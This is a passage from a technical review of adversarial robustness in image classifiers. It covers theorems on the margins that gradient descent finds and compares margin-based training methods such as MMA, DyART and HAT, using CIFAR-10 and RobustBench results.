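| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes) exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between classes is larger than the usual attack size.

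Yang and colleagues prove that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. Any point less than r from a cat is more than r from every dog, so it is still labeled a cat. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is "not intrinsic". The theorem does not apply to the data of Tsipras and colleagues, because their Gaussian noise is unbounded and the two classes therefore overlap.

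The argument is weakest where it moves from a sample to the whole distribution. In the example with 10,000 numbers, a sample would also look extremely well separated. Even the closest pair of opposite-class examples among 50,000 would differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, yet a shift of 0.05 per coordinate makes the classes identical. Independent random points in high dimensions are nearly always far apart, so large distances between examples don't show that the classes themselves are separated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about the full distribution while their measurements are of finite datasets, but they argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since they found none between the test and training images.

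Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because it is accurate and such small changes don't affect it. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a reason not to conclude from this that a network can learn a robust classifier from examples. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of data distributions that each allow a perfectly robust classifier. The sign of a single coordinate always gives the class, so a learning algorithm easily finds a linear classifier with perfect test accuracy. Neither fact guarantees that any algorithm can find the robust classifier from the same examples.

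Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that ordinary training can place the boundary closer to the training images than it needs to be. With ordinary training, their CIFAR-10 network had 100% training accuracy and 93.8% test accuracy, but under a maximum-norm attack of size 0.031 its accuracy fell to 0% on both training and test images. With adversarial training, the same kind of network kept 93.5% accuracy on the training images under attack. A boundary more than 0.031 from nearly all the training images was therefore possible, but ordinary training placed it within that distance of every one.

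However, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was only 43.5% on the test images, and its ordinary test accuracy fell to 83.5%. Much larger input margins on the training set thus went with a worse network, by the usual measure. (The attack took only ten steps, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.)

The loss of ordinary accuracy from robust training varies a great deal between datasets. On MNIST, a robust training method called TRADES raised a larger network's accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 98.7% without lowering its ordinary accuracy of 99.5%. On SVHN, the best combination of robust training and dropout reached 95.2% ordinary accuracy, against 96.7% for ordinary training with dropout. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with the full dataset.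 These results suggest that the trade-off depends at least partly on the training method and the amount of data, though they don't rule out some unavoidable loss for photographs.

### Which margin gradient descent maximizes

Ordinary training leaves room for larger margins, which is puzzling because theorems about gradient descent, the standard training method, seem to imply that trained networks should be robust. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a linear classifier on separable data, theorists have proved that these adjustments gradually lead to the boundary of the support vector machine, the one farthest from the closest training example. A similar theorem holds for many deep networks.

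The theorem for deep networks comes from Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and from later work by Ji and Telgarsky (2020). It applies to two-class problems with labels y = ±1. The network computes a single score f(x; θ), where θ is its weights and biases, and predicts the sign of the score. The output margin is y·f(x; θ). The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by a positive number α multiplies the score by α^L for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network with biases only in its first layer is homogeneous with L = 2.

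Suppose training uses the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) or the exponential loss, and proceeds in infinitely small steps, an idealization called gradient flow. If the loss ever becomes small enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side, then the loss goes to zero, the parameters grow without limit, and their direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

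minimize ½‖θ‖² such that y_i·f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

A stationary point, here called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be even a local optimum.

To see which margin this involves, take any network that classifies the training set correctly, and let m be its smallest output margin. Dividing all its parameters by m^(1/L) makes that margin exactly 1 and the length of the parameter vector ‖θ‖/m^(1/L). Making this length as small as possible is the same as making

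m / ‖θ‖^L

as large as possible. This is an output margin normalized by the size of the parameters. Distance in input space appears nowhere in it.

A linear score w·x has L = 1, so the quotient is m/‖w‖, which is the distance to the boundary. The quotient equals the distance because w is both the parameter vector and the gradient of the score with respect to the input. In a network the parameters and the gradient differ, and only the gradient appears in the linearized input margin.

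For a two-layer ReLU network, a large quotient does guarantee some distance from the boundary. The score can change by at most ½‖θ‖² per unit of distance, so the input margin is at least 2m/‖θ‖². But as with other Lipschitz bounds, the true distance may be far greater, and increasing this lower bound can reduce the true distance.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example where this happens. In 10,000 dimensions, let training example i have the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. Half of the 10,000 examples are positive and half negative. Any two of them are 141 apart, so there is room for margins of about 70. They compare two networks that have one hidden neuron for each example:

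- In the robust network, each neuron has a negative bias, so it is active only close to its own example. At every other example it is firmly switched off.
- In the fragile network, the biases are zero. At every other example the neuron is exactly on the point of switching on.

A third network is even smaller, with only two neurons. One responds to the sum of all the positive coordinates and the other to the sum of all the negative ones. All three networks classify every example correctly with an output margin of exactly 1. In the table, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are scaled to make ‖θ‖² as small as possible without changing the scores.

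| Network | ‖θ‖² | Guaranteed distance | Actual input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, negative biases | 20,004 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 200 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| Two shared neurons | 2.83 | 0.71 | 1 |

The quantity in the theorem ranks the networks in the reverse order of their input margins. Sharing neurons among examples greatly reduces the weight needed, because a neuron that handles 5,000 perpendicular examples needs a weight vector only √5,000, or about 71, times as long as a neuron that handles one. The robust network's large biases add to its weight without increasing the output margin, but they prevent small changes to the input from activating the other neurons.

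### One small change that fools every example

Vardi and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. They consider training examples of length √d in d dimensions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. The number of examples, m, can be at most about d/3 if they are exactly perpendicular and roughly √d if they point in random directions. Each class must contain at least a fixed share of the examples.

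Under these conditions, some two-layer ReLU network classifies every training example correctly with input margins proportional to √d, the same scale as the distances between examples. But every KKT point, whatever the network's width, has input margins at most on the order of √(d/m). When m is proportional to d, a perturbation of roughly constant length is therefore enough to change the network's classification, however large d is. The same perturbation works for the whole training set when it is added to negative examples and subtracted from positive ones.

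The fooling direction is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. At a KKT point, each neuron's weights are a combination of training examples. Neurons that raise the score point towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and neurons that lower it do the reverse. Moving an input against the fooling direction therefore weakens the response of every neuron that raises the score and strengthens the response of every neuron that lowers it.

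A small movement is enough because its effects on the score add up across many directions. Shifting an input by a small amount s along each of m perpendicular example directions moves it a total distance of s√m and changes the score by about m·s/√d. Bringing a score of 1 down to zero therefore takes s = √d/m, which is a total distance of √(d/m). In the network with two shared neurons, this means shifting each of the 10,000 coordinates by 0.01, for a total distance of 1. The same shift barely changes the robust network's score, because the negative biases keep the irrelevant neurons switched off.

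In the first example of this section, 10,000 weak signals also added up in one direction, but they were all the information available. Here, each example has a strong signal of its own, which the trained network fails to treat separately.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points with random labels, in up to 1,000 dimensions. The fooling direction still worked far beyond the theorem's limit, with as many as d^1.5 training examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed how far a point had to move in that direction to change class. They measured only examples whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest, but these made up at least 92% of each training set.

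Their theorem concerns training examples and not test error, which Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) address in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. In their setting, the data form k clusters, and each cluster has a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and random noise spreads the examples around them. The training set can contain far more examples than there are dimensions, but not far more clusters.

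They prove three things, each of which holds with high probability when d is large:

1. If the training set has at least k·(ln d)² examples, every KKT point has a very small test error. The width of the network doesn't matter, so even an enormous network doesn't overfit harmfully. Up to the logarithm, no method could manage with fewer examples, because it needs to see every cluster.
2. If both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a single change of length about √(d/k) flips the prediction for nearly all new examples.
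3. A two-layer network with one neuron per cluster is also accurate, and changing its prediction takes a change longer than √d/8.

So training finds an accurate network even though an equally accurate one with much larger margins exists. The gap between their margins widens as the number of clusters grows. With only a few clusters, √(d/k) is close to √d, so the theorem shows little difference between the two.

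Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, simply copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust at the scale of √d. The trained network behaves more like a linear classifier that adds up evidence from all k clusters. This is also accurate on these data, but it is sensitive to changes in k directions at once, whereas the robust network is sensitive to only one direction near any given example.

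### When training finds the robust solution

A KKT point describes where training would end up after infinite time. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead followed the weights through a finite number of gradient descent steps. They used clusters with exactly perpendicular centres and trained only the first layer of a two-layer network, starting from very small weights. Every neuron came to point along a nearly equally weighted average of the cluster centres of its class. This is the network with two shared neurons from the table, except that it has many copies of each neuron. Its test accuracy is almost perfect, but its robust radius is about √k times smaller than the best possible.

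Li and colleagues also prove that more detailed labels can solve the problem in their setting. If the training labels identify each example's cluster, and not just its class, each neuron aligns with a single cluster. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant. The labels alone don't guarantee this, since Li and colleagues also construct a network that identifies every cluster correctly and is still fragile. Gradient descent reaches the robust network instead, so its implicit bias helps here.

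Their experiments with 18-layer residual networks support this. They split the classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and those of MNIST into odd and even digits. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust at telling the two groups apart than networks trained on only the two group labels. But ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are already trained on all ten labels and are still very fragile. Feature averaging can explain this only if it occurs among features within each class, and nobody has labels for those features.

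*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) changes the bias in another way, by replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version. For inputs of length 1, this version multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weight vector, so a neuron responds less to inputs that aren't well aligned with its weights. With p = 1 it is an ordinary ReLU.

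The effect appears early in training, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction. With p = 1, every cluster that activates a neuron pulls on it equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the square of the cosine between the neuron and the cluster, so a cluster at a cosine of 0.9 pulls nine times as hard as one at 0.3, and the neuron turns towards the cluster it is already closest to.

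For K clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, the averaging classifier withstands changes of up to about 1/√K (0.22 for 20 clusters), and the classifier with separate clusters withstands up to about √2/2 (0.71). In 2024 Min and Vidal conjectured that training leads to these two classifiers. Li and colleagues confirmed the conjecture for ReLUs in a slightly different setting. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved it for polynomial ReLUs with p above 2, using a squared-error loss and very small initial weights. They also proved that no accurate classifier can withstand changes of length √2/2 on these data, so the trained network is nearly as robust as possible.

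In a simulation with 20 clusters, two- and four-layer ReLU networks, a network with a smooth activation function and a linear classifier all fell well short of this optimum. The polynomial version also made a two-layer network more robust and slightly more accurate at telling odd from even MNIST digits. But the network's neurons didn't learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden activations stay more varied.

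Even when the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the largest possible input margin, reaching it may take far too long. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied perhaps the simplest case, a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The input margin is largest when the boundary is at 0, where it equals 1, and gradient descent does converge to that boundary.

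The position of the boundary is a difference of biases divided by a difference of weights. The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps. The error in the boundary's position therefore shrinks like 1/ln t for almost every starting point. Halving the error means squaring the number of steps, so if reaching a certain error takes a thousand steps, reaching half that error takes a million and reaching a quarter of it takes a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, but they prove the slow rate only for the two-neuron network.

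### Assumptions that real networks break

These theorems establish that gradient descent can miss a robust network that exists. Whether it fails for the same reason on photographs is much less certain, because practical networks violate most of the assumptions:

- **Architecture.** The results on fragility cover two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. The theorem of Lyu and Li also covers deeper networks, but biases after the first layer break the homogeneity it requires.
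- **Training time.** Convergence to a KKT point takes infinitely long. To come close, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the learning rate until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, and practical training stops long before that.
- **Data.** Real photographs don't form round clusters with perpendicular centres. Pictures of cats and dogs have a great deal in common, such as bright skies and dark corners.
- **Size and starting point.** Li and colleagues assume very small initial weights and a dimension that grows at least like k¹⁰, which for ten clusters would mean about ten billion dimensions. Their own simulation with ten clusters showed feature averaging in only 3,072 dimensions, so this condition is probably much stricter than necessary.

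Real networks match the theory in some ways. Researchers have found single perturbations that fool an image classifier on many images, and perturbations that fool more than one network. Both findings follow from the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, in which the fooling direction depends on the data but not on the particular network or example.

The theory doesn't explain why Paiton and colleagues found close boundary points around each CIFAR-10 image in up to 50 directions at right angles to each other. A two-class network that averages its features has a flat boundary wherever both of its averaging neurons are active. Their search started with the direction of the nearest boundary point. Every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to a flat boundary, so the search would have found such a boundary only once. This simple form of feature averaging can therefore only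 partly explain why accurate image classifiers have such small input margins.

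## Training networks to have large margins

Ordinary training often puts the decision boundary closer to the training examples than necessary, so researchers have changed the training objective to move it farther away. Some objectives enlarge an estimate of the input margin, some act on the nearest boundary point itself, and others enlarge only hidden or output margins. Papers on nearly all of them report better robustness, but several of these gains shrink or become doubtful under stronger attacks.

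### A penalty on small linearized margins

Elsayed and colleagues penalize a network whenever an example's linearized margin falls short of a target distance γ. For an example of class y and a rival class i, the penalty at a given layer is

max{0, γ − (f_y − f_i) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_i‖_q},

where the fraction is the linearized margin at that layer, with a minus sign if the rival scores higher. With γ = 3, an example 1 unit inside its own region costs 2, an example 1 unit outside it costs 4, and an example more than 3 units inside costs nothing. The full objective adds up these penalties over all examples and all chosen layers, using either the sum or the largest penalty over the rival classes. It also includes a small amount of cross-entropy loss, which made training faster.

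Updating the weights requires differentiating this penalty, which already contains a gradient. The exact derivative therefore involves second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. To avoid them, Elsayed and colleagues recompute the gradient norm at every step but treat it as a constant when they differentiate. On MNIST, this approximation made almost no difference to accuracy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

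The shortcut treats the denominator as fixed during each update, so the only way to lower the penalty is to raise the score difference. Scaling up all the scores therefore appears to lower the penalty, although it changes neither the linearized margin nor the boundary.

The target margins γ were also very high. On CIFAR-10, γ was between 5,000 and 20,000, while the average linearized input margin on test images reached only about 100 (compared with about 70 for cross-entropy). The penalty at the input layer must therefore almost never have been zero, so in practice it rewarded larger margins for all examples, including those already far from the boundary.

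The table compares the accuracy of networks trained with cross-entropy and with the best version of the large-margin loss. In the last two rows, an attack changes each pixel value by up to ε = 0.1.

| Test | Cross-entropy (%) | Large-margin loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all training data | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet, all training data | 78 | 78 |
| MNIST, 80% of training labels wrong | 93.9 | 96.4 |
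| MNIST, attack designed on another network | 67 | 90 |
| ImageNet, one-step attack | 33 | 44 |

With a full set of correctly labelled data, larger margins didn't improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, the large-margin loss and cross-entropy both reached about 90%. The large-margin loss helped when data were scarce or mislabelled. It was more accurate than cross-entropy by about 3.7 points with only 68 MNIST images, by 2.5 points with 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10, and by 4 to 10 points when some CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. The gain depended on the norm, and the maximum-norm version did slightly worse than cross-entropy on mislabelled MNIST images.

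Networks with the penalty at every layer did better than those with it only at the input, even against attacks that change the input. These results support large margins throughout the network more than large input margins in particular.

### Why the attack matters

A linearized margin can grow without the boundary moving, because the gradient around an example becomes smaller. In the earlier saturated example, replacing 1 − exp(−x) with 1 − exp(−2x) leaves the boundary at 0, but the estimated distance from x = 2 rises from 6.4 to 26.8. Small gradients also make a network harder to attack with methods that follow the gradient, so a network can pass a weak test without being any more robust.

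Elsayed and colleagues attacked networks only with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, and a version that repeats this in smaller steps. The ordinary ImageNet network still classified 33% of images correctly under the one-step attack. For comparison, AutoAttack reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy at ε = 8/255, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks.

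AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the boundary search FAB, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. PGD repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss, then moves the image back within the permitted distance of the original. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports that some of the four fail dramatically on certain classifiers, but that at least one always works well.

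### The smallest margin and the average margin

A training objective can focus on the smallest margins or raise the average. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that as ordinary training enlarges the smallest margin, it reduces the average one. They trained a linear classifier, for which distances to the boundary can be computed exactly, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The smallest margin kept rising towards that of the support vector machine. The average margin fell sharply early in training and kept falling after the training error reached zero. The test error never rose, so they rule out overfitting as the cause.

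A small example suggests why this happens. Suppose nine positive examples lie at (10, 0) and one lies at (0, 1). Suppose also that the negative examples are their mirror images and the boundary passes through the origin.

- **After one step.** Starting from zero weights, gradient descent first moves the weights in the direction of the average positive example, (9, 0.1). The boundary is then about 10 away from nine of the examples but only 0.01 away from the tenth, and the average margin is 9.
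- **After long training.** The nine easy examples soon have such large output margins that they hardly affect the loss, and the tenth increasingly determines how the boundary turns. The weights end up pointing along (1, 10), where all ten margins are about 1.

The smallest margin has grown about ninetyfold, while the average has fallen to a ninth of its early value.

Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10, where they could only estimate the distances. They conclude that networks become accurate by enlarging the smallest margin and become fragile as the average margin shrinks. The claim about fragility is more convincing than the claim about accuracy. The smallest margin and accuracy changed together during training, which doesn't establish that the margin caused the accuracy, and the boosting algorithm arc-gv had already produced larger smallest margins with worse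 accuracy. Wu and Yu also note that the smallest and average margins needn't conflict, for example on highly symmetric data.

As a remedy, they reward large margins at the last hidden layer, up to a cap, and add a penalty that pushes every weight matrix towards being orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix doesn't stretch any vector. If every layer met this condition, an input change of length r could move the last hidden activation vector by at most r, so a large hidden margin would guarantee an input margin at least as large.

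The full method raised the average estimated input margin of a fully connected MNIST network from 0.80 to 1.41. Accuracy under a Euclidean PGD attack of size 1 rose from 49% to 81%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.0%. Most of the margin increase came from limiting how much the layers stretch their inputs, since the orthogonality penalty alone raised the average margin to 1.36. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised a similar network's average margin from 0.17 to 0.54, and ordinary accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%.

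Their results for a convolutional MNIST network are harder to believe. With the new objective, accuracy was 97.6% under attacks of size 1 and 97.3% under attacks of size 2. Even the ordinary network kept 87.5% accuracy at size 2, whereas Paiton and colleagues found that only about 2% of correctly classified images had margins above 2 in the ordinary MNIST network they measured. When accuracy hardly falls as the permitted change doubles, the attack is most likely failing.

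### Pushing the nearest boundary point away

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *MMA Training* that training methods based on linearized margins had not achieved strong robustness. They instead propose max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which searches for the boundary point nearest to a training example and raises the correct class's score there.

The Euclidean norm is the simplest case for showing why this enlarges the input margin. Let g(x; θ) be the output margin of a network with weights θ, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to x, so that g(x̂; θ) = 0. All gradients below are evaluated at x̂.

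1. The shortest line from x to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The direction from x to x̂ is therefore u = −∇ₓg / ‖∇ₓg‖, which has length 1.
2. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the score at x̂ by ∇_θg·Δθ. The boundary point must then move by some Δx̂ that restores the tie, so ∇ₓg·Δx̂ + ∇_θg·Δθ = 0.
3. The distance from x to the boundary grows by u·Δx̂. Substituting the first two steps gives

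   change in input margin = (∇_θg·Δθ) / ‖∇ₓg‖.

If an update raises the correct class's lead by 0.1 at x̂, the boundary point nearest x, and the lead changes there by 2 per unit of distance, the boundary moves 0.05 further from x. Raising the score at x itself doesn't guarantee that the boundary moves away. The derivation assumes smooth scores and a single nearest boundary point. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that some change to the weights both lowers the loss at x̂ and enlarges the margin.

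In practice, MMA training treats each batch of examples as follows:

1. For each correctly classified example, use PGD to find a direction in which the network is vulnerable.
2. Search along that direction for the point where the classes tie.
3. If this point is closer than a limit d_max, train the network to assign it to the correct class.
4. Train on the original examples as well, including the misclassified ones.

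The last step also mattered for the correctly classified examples. When Ding and colleagues left those examples out of the ordinary training, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD was worse at finding boundary points. So even a method that works at the boundary needs useful gradients between the images and the boundary.

### How this differs from adversarial training

For each training image, standard adversarial training looks for the change of size at most ε that increases the loss most, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The limit ε is the same for every image. Ding and colleagues show that the effect of this training on an image depends on whether ε is smaller or larger than the image's margin.

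Suppose the margin is 1. With ε = 0.5, the altered image is still on the correct side of the boundary. If the correct class leads by 2 there, training increases the smallest distance at which that lead falls to 2. The boundary is farther out, so this distance is a lower bound on the margin. With ε = 3, the altered image is well past the boundary, and training can reduce the wrong class's lead there while the boundary at distance 1 stays where it is or moves closer.

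This prediction fits their experiments. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with ε = 24/255 under the maximum norm failed, reaching only 10.9% ordinary accuracy. Increasing ε gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the data raised this to 58.4%. In a separate comparison under the Euclidean norm, 37.8% of 500 training images had estimated margins below 0.05 after adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Adversarial training had enlarged margins that were already large and left many hard images close to the boundary.

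The gain in robustness was less clear. Under the maximum norm, one MMA network had 84.4% accuracy without an attack and 47.2% under attack at ε = 8/255. A network trained with standard adversarial training at the same ε had 85.1% and 46.5%. The MMA network did better under a larger attack, with 18.9% accuracy compared with 12.3% at ε = 16/255.

These figures come from 320 PGD attacks per image, some designed on other networks. AutoAttack later lowered the MMA network's 47.2% to 41.4%, according to RobustBench. But a network trained with TRADES, which balances accuracy against robustness, scored 52.9% in Ding and colleagues' test and 53.1% on RobustBench, with a slightly smaller ε. Testing with hundreds of attacks of the same kind had therefore overstated the robustness of the MMA network in particular.

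### Controlling how the boundary moves

In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) extend the margin derivative to other norms, including the maximum norm, by replacing the Euclidean length of ∇ₓg with its dual norm. They use this derivative to measure how fast the boundary moves away from each example during training, where a negative speed means the boundary is moving closer.

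They ran a single step of adversarial training on each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks and measured the speed of the decision boundary relative to each image in that batch. Among correctly classified images with a margin below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the step trained on those images.

Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives each correctly classified image with input margin R a cost of

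exp(−αR) / α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The slope of this loss is −exp(−αR), so enlarging a small margin lowers the total more than enlarging a large one by the same amount. But on CIFAR-10, with α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the slope's magnitude falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 just below the threshold. The smallest margins therefore got only slightly more weight than others below the threshold, and the main difference was between images below and above it.

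DyART finds boundary points with an adapted version of FAB. To avoid checking every rival class separately, it replaces the highest rival score with a smooth approximation that is never lower than that score. This puts the approximate boundary slightly closer to the image than the true one, so if the search finds the nearest point on the approximate boundary, the distance to it is a lower bound on the true margin. Training starts with ten ordinary passes through the data because the method needs correctly classified images.

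On one of the two networks, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the most vulnerable images in a single step of DyART, down from 29.2%. The table shows DyART's results after a full training run. All the networks have the same architecture, and the last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
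| Adversarial training | 85.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 64.6 | 38.2 | 7.6 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.0 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 17.0 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 20.8 |

DyART was 1.5 points more accurate than adversarial training against attacks of size 8/255, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was about 1.6 points better on both measures. MMA did worse than adversarial training at every attack size, even though it is designed to increase the input margin directly. This is possibly because its weight updates leave out the factor 1/‖∇ₓg‖, so they don't follow the derivative of the margin exactly.

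GAIRAT and MAIL-TRADES weight altered images by indirect measures of how close the originals are to the boundary. GAIRAT counts the attack steps needed to change the prediction, and MAIL-TRADES uses output margins. Both were less robust at 8/255 than adversarial training and TRADES. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor measures of distance. That is plausible for output margins, which don't always rank examples in the same order as input margins.

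More training data had a much larger effect than the choice between DyART and adversarial training. With 10 million synthetic images, DyART reached 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 63.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, a gain of about 9 points in the latter. RobustBench also lists a network of the same architecture, from research on synthetic training images, with 92.4% ordinary and 67.3% robust accuracy, but that network used 20 million synthetic images.

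DyART also differs from Elsayed and colleagues' method in several ways at once, including its search for boundary points, its exponential loss function and its initial period of ordinary training. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) point out in *Does simple trump complex?* that it is unclear which elements of such methods contribute most to robustness.

### Margins that are larger than necessary

Moving the boundary away from the cats moves it towards the dogs, and if it passes real dogs, the network becomes less accurate. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training enlarges the margin more than necessary along certain directions, which lowers accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same argument and calls such boundaries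 over-inclusive.

To limit the excess, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli propose Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), which adds wrongly labelled examples during training. If they are right, this should raise ordinary accuracy without making the network less robust. RobustBench allows HAT to be compared with another method that used the same architectures and the same number of synthetic images, one million.

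| Architecture | Method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Other method | 83.5 | 56.7 |
| PreActResNet-18 | HAT | 86.9 | 57.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Other method | 87.3 | 60.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | HAT | 88.2 | 61.0 |

In both cases, HAT was slightly more robust and also more accurate, by 3.3 points for the smaller network and 0.8 for the larger one. Two different research groups trained the networks, so other differences between their methods may have contributed. But the comparison suggests that part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training is avoidable, and that a training method should limit how far it enlarges each margin. MMA and DyART set this limit with a fixed threshold, although the room for a margin differs between images and between directions.

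### Angular margins in the last layer

Face-recognition systems often use another kind of large-margin loss, which acts only on the last hidden layer. Ignoring biases, the score of class k is

w_k·h = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k,

where h is the activation vector, w_k is the class's weight vector and θ_k is the angle between them. A network can raise its output margins simply by making these vectors longer. Angular-margin losses prevent this by rescaling all of them to length 1, so that only the angles matter. They then make the task harder during training, for example by subtracting a margin m from the correct class's cosine. The correct class leads only if

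cos θ_y − m > cos θ_k for every rival k.

With m = 0.35, a cosine of 0.90 for the correct class is enough only if the cosine for every other class is below 0.55. Activation vectors from the same class therefore have to point in similar directions, well away from those of other classes.

This enlarges a normalized hidden margin, but it does not limit how far the earlier layers can rotate the activation vector when a few pixels change. Separating classes in the hidden layers has failed as a defence before. RobustBench lists one network trained by restricting the hidden space and another trained by clustering. Their accuracies on unperturbed images are 89.2% and 91.0%, but AutoAttack reduces them to 0.28% and 0%.

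An angular-margin loss can be combined with adversarial training, which acts on the input. One network on the leaderboard trained this way has 85.1% ordinary accuracy and 53.7% robust accuracy for perturbations of size 8/255. A network with the same architecture, trained adversarially with a standard loss, has 85.3% and 53.4%, so any benefit from the angular loss was small.

### Larger output margins and stable predictions

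*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, March 2026) presents MaCS, a method that enlarges output margins instead. MaCS adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first is max(0, 1 − m)², where m is the output margin, and it penalizes every example whose correct class leads by less than 1. The second penalizes differences between the class probabilities for an image and for a slightly noisy or blurred copy of it.

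The two terms correspond to the two parts of the Lipschitz bound, which guarantees a large input margin if the output margin is large and the scores change slowly. On CIFAR-100, MaCS raised the average output margin from 2.31 to 3.64, while the overall size of the scores grew by only about 6%, so it did more than scale them up. The scores also changed 28% less under random noise. But the guarantee depends on the maximum rate at which the scores can change, and Khazem acknowledges that stable predictions under random noise don't imply a limit on that rate.

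MaCS had the best accuracy in 27 of 38 combinations of dataset and architecture. For ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100. However, Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10, so MaCS may partly have made up for weak training.

Larger output margins alone explain little of the improvement. In another CIFAR-100 network, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 75.9% with the margin term alone, to 76.2% with the consistency term alone, and to 77.7% with both.

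"Robust" in this study means accurate on images with common kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, bad weather or compression. Khazem didn't run an adversarial attack. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on damaged images rose from 39.9% to 43.5% in the main results, but from 42.4% to only 43.1% in a breakdown by type of damage. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on weather damage and 1.3 points on digital damage, neither of which overlaps with the noise and blur used in training.

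### Accuracy, robustness or both?

Training that enlarges input margins has clearly improved robustness. In April 2026, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 73.7% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, where an ordinary network had 0%. It was trained adversarially, partly on 300 million synthetic images, and was much larger than the networks compared above. Methods that explicitly target the margin have improved on adversarial training by at most a few percentage points, and MMA did worse than adversarial training.

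Training for large margins has usually lowered ordinary accuracy, though the drop can be small. The same top-ranked network had 93.7% ordinary accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network. Two leaderboard entries exceed 95% ordinary accuracy and keep about 70% and 68% accuracy under attack, but both combine several networks.

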